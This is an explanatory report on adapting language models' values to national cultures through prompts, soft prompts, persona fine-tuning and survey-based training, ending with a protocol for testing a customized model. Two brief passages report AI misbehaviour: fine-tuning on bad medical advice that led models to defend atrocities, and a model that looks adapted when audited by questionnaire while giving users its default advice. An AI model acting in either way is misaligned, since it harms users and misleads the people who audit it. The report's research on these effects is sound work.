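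Qwen's ratings of God's importance also rose, although it was trained on the answers of Chinese people, most of whom say that God matters little to them. Since ratings rose both after training on American answers and after training on Chinese ones, the training may have changed how the models use numbered scales more than how they represent either country. It also changed answers for people it wasn't meant to affect. A prompt rarely does this, because its effect ends with the conversation.

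A model can also be fine-tuned on the answers it gives when playing a persona. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024), a Llama model answered about 13,000 invented survey questions, first without a culture and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the persona answers that differed from the default and trained the model on them. With the country still named in the prompt, the model's average match with the World Values Survey rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100. A model without this fine-tuning improved about as much, to 67.5, when the prompt asked it to consider how the country relates to other cultures.

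| Method | What it changes | Main result | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed value personas (Greco and colleagues) | The prompt's text | Answers spread much wider than national averages | Questionnaires only |
| Soft prompts (Masoud and colleagues) | Learned numbers placed before the prompt | Smaller error on Hofstede's questionnaire in 15 of 16 cases | Two questionnaires, a test of cultural knowledge and replies that other models judged |
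| Fine-tuning on people's survey answers (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | Added weights | Better match for the target groups in one of two models | One survey question |
| Fine-tuning on persona answers (Xu and colleagues) | Added weights | Match up by about 1 point in 100 with a simple prompt | World Values Survey only |

None of these results shows a model giving people in a particular country advice they consider better. Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. Character training, for example, made a Llama model defend a persona's claims, but it used a long description of a character rather than a table of survey answers.

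### Questionnaires and real situations

Survey answers might still be a reasonable training target if they predicted what people value in particular situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* provides data on this from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They completed Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire and Hofstede's module, then chose realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their own culture. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote the response they thought right.

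The researchers took pairs of values that a person had ranked in a situation and checked whether the person's questionnaire answers ranked them the same way. They did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, since the short questionnaire has only two or three items for each value and a language model had to match the values people selected in each situation to Schwartz's ten. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), while self-direction was far ahead in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A model with one fixed level of conformity for Japan or China would be wrong on one of these subjects.

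Ratings of replies are another common source of training data, but they may reflect helpfulness more than values. The same researchers examined users' explanations of why they preferred one reply to another in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer who trained a model on such preferences to make its values more Korean might mostly make it more helpful and mistake that for a change in values.

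More than 80% of the participants considered cultural alignment at least somewhat necessary. They saw the most need for it in problem solving, ethical questions, planning, and advice on personal matters and relationships. People who agreed to take part in a study of cultural values may care about it more than most. Still, the tasks they named mainly involve helping somebody decide what to do, and the customization methods were hardly tested on those.

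### The case for keeping adaptation shallow

If prompts could change a model's values completely, they could also change the ones that protect people. Abiri quotes a passage in Anthropic's constitution that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. An operator working for an authoritarian government could call that refusal a foreign value. Pourdavood's survey profile includes opposition to military rule and to parents beating their children, alongside liberal views on sex and religion. A prompt that moved the whole profile towards national opinion would also move the views on military rule and beating children. Pourdavood does not argue for this, and explicitly denies claiming that Claude should endorse harmful practices.

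Deep changes may also spread beyond the values they were meant to alter. Dang and colleagues' steering changed a second value along with the intended one, fine-tuning Bielik on American data changed how it answered as a Chinese person, and training on bad medical advice made other models defend atrocities. None of these experiments tested whether a cultural adjustment weakens honesty or safety, but they give developers reason to check before allowing one.

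However, shallow adaptation can stereotype a community instead of serving it. For example, a chatbot might mention Ramadan and family honor but give the same recommendations it would give a Swede. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, models told to speak as members of a community matched what people believed their community expected more closely than what those people valued themselves. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older adults. A persona may therefore repeat conventional opinions that many of its users privately reject.

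Shallow adaptation can also hide the developer's values. If a model gives local answers to a questionnaire but still gives users its default advice, a government or operator that audits it by questionnaire will conclude that it has adapted. In a related criticism, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the language of Anthropic's constitution risks obscuring who holds power over the model's behavior and who is accountable for it.

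The two sides are easier to reconcile than they seem, because some of a model's values can be more adjustable than others. A model could safely follow its users on how much weight to give parents' wishes, how bluntly to criticize a friend and how large a part religion should play in a decision, but not on whether to lie to them. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a father asking how to persuade his daughter to accept an arranged marriage. The model could follow his values if this is a matter of family custom, but not if it threatens her freedom. Survey data can't settle which it is, and the answer may depend on what the daughter wants.

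Adjusting a model's values by country is also crude. Among participants from the four Asian countries, the average difference in Schwartz's values between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between countries. The researchers suggest using a community's values as a first guess and letting what the user says override it. An Egyptian user who rejects the majority's view on marriage could then get advice that fits their own view, which a model that strictly followed the Egyptian majority would not give.

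### What developers fix and what they leave open

Developers' published rules already divide values in roughly this way. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic first, then operators, then users, and makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. Operators can therefore give cultural instructions within the limits Anthropic sets, and users can do so within the limits the operator sets. Anthropic also expects variation that nobody has requested, since it wants Claude to have "sound values that can be applied contextually".

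OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This leaves a good deal of room for cultural instructions, but it relies on people to write them, because a model has little to follow when a user never mentions a cultural preference.

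Some critics want communities to write the rules themselves. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that the newest Claude constitution is hard to adapt because its parts depend on one another, so anyone changing it must either accept most groups of values whole or revise the document heavily. The paper outlines a Danish constitution that would start from existing laws and traditions and treat the law as a minimum. The values would then come from a source that Danes recognize and can change by voting. In a country whose laws punish dissent or homosexuality, the same method would write those punishments into the model, so it cannot replace limits that apply everywhere.

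### Testing a customized model on its own tasks

An operator doesn't have to resolve this dispute to find out whether a customization works. It has to test the model on the job the model will do. For a service that gives career advice in Egypt, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect real requests from the people who will use the service, in the languages and dialects they write in.
2. Get replies from the model with and without the customization, several times each.
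3. Have people from that community, of different ages and backgrounds, compare the replies without knowing which is which. Ask them separately whether a reply is helpful and whether it gives the right weight to the considerations that matter to them.
4. Repeat the comparison late in long conversations and after a user has objected to the advice.
5. Check that answers on safety and honesty have not changed, and that users from other groups do not get worse advice.

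Testing more requests gives a more precise estimate of how often raters prefer the customized reply. If they prefer it in 60 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the customization might have had almost no effect. If they prefer it in 240 of 400, the interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

The test must include replies from the uncustomized model, because it might give equally good advice without the prompt. A third set of replies, from a model told only to ask about the user's circumstances before advising, would show whether a cultural profile helps more than asking questions does. The operator also has to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model, because a new version may respond differently to the same prompt.
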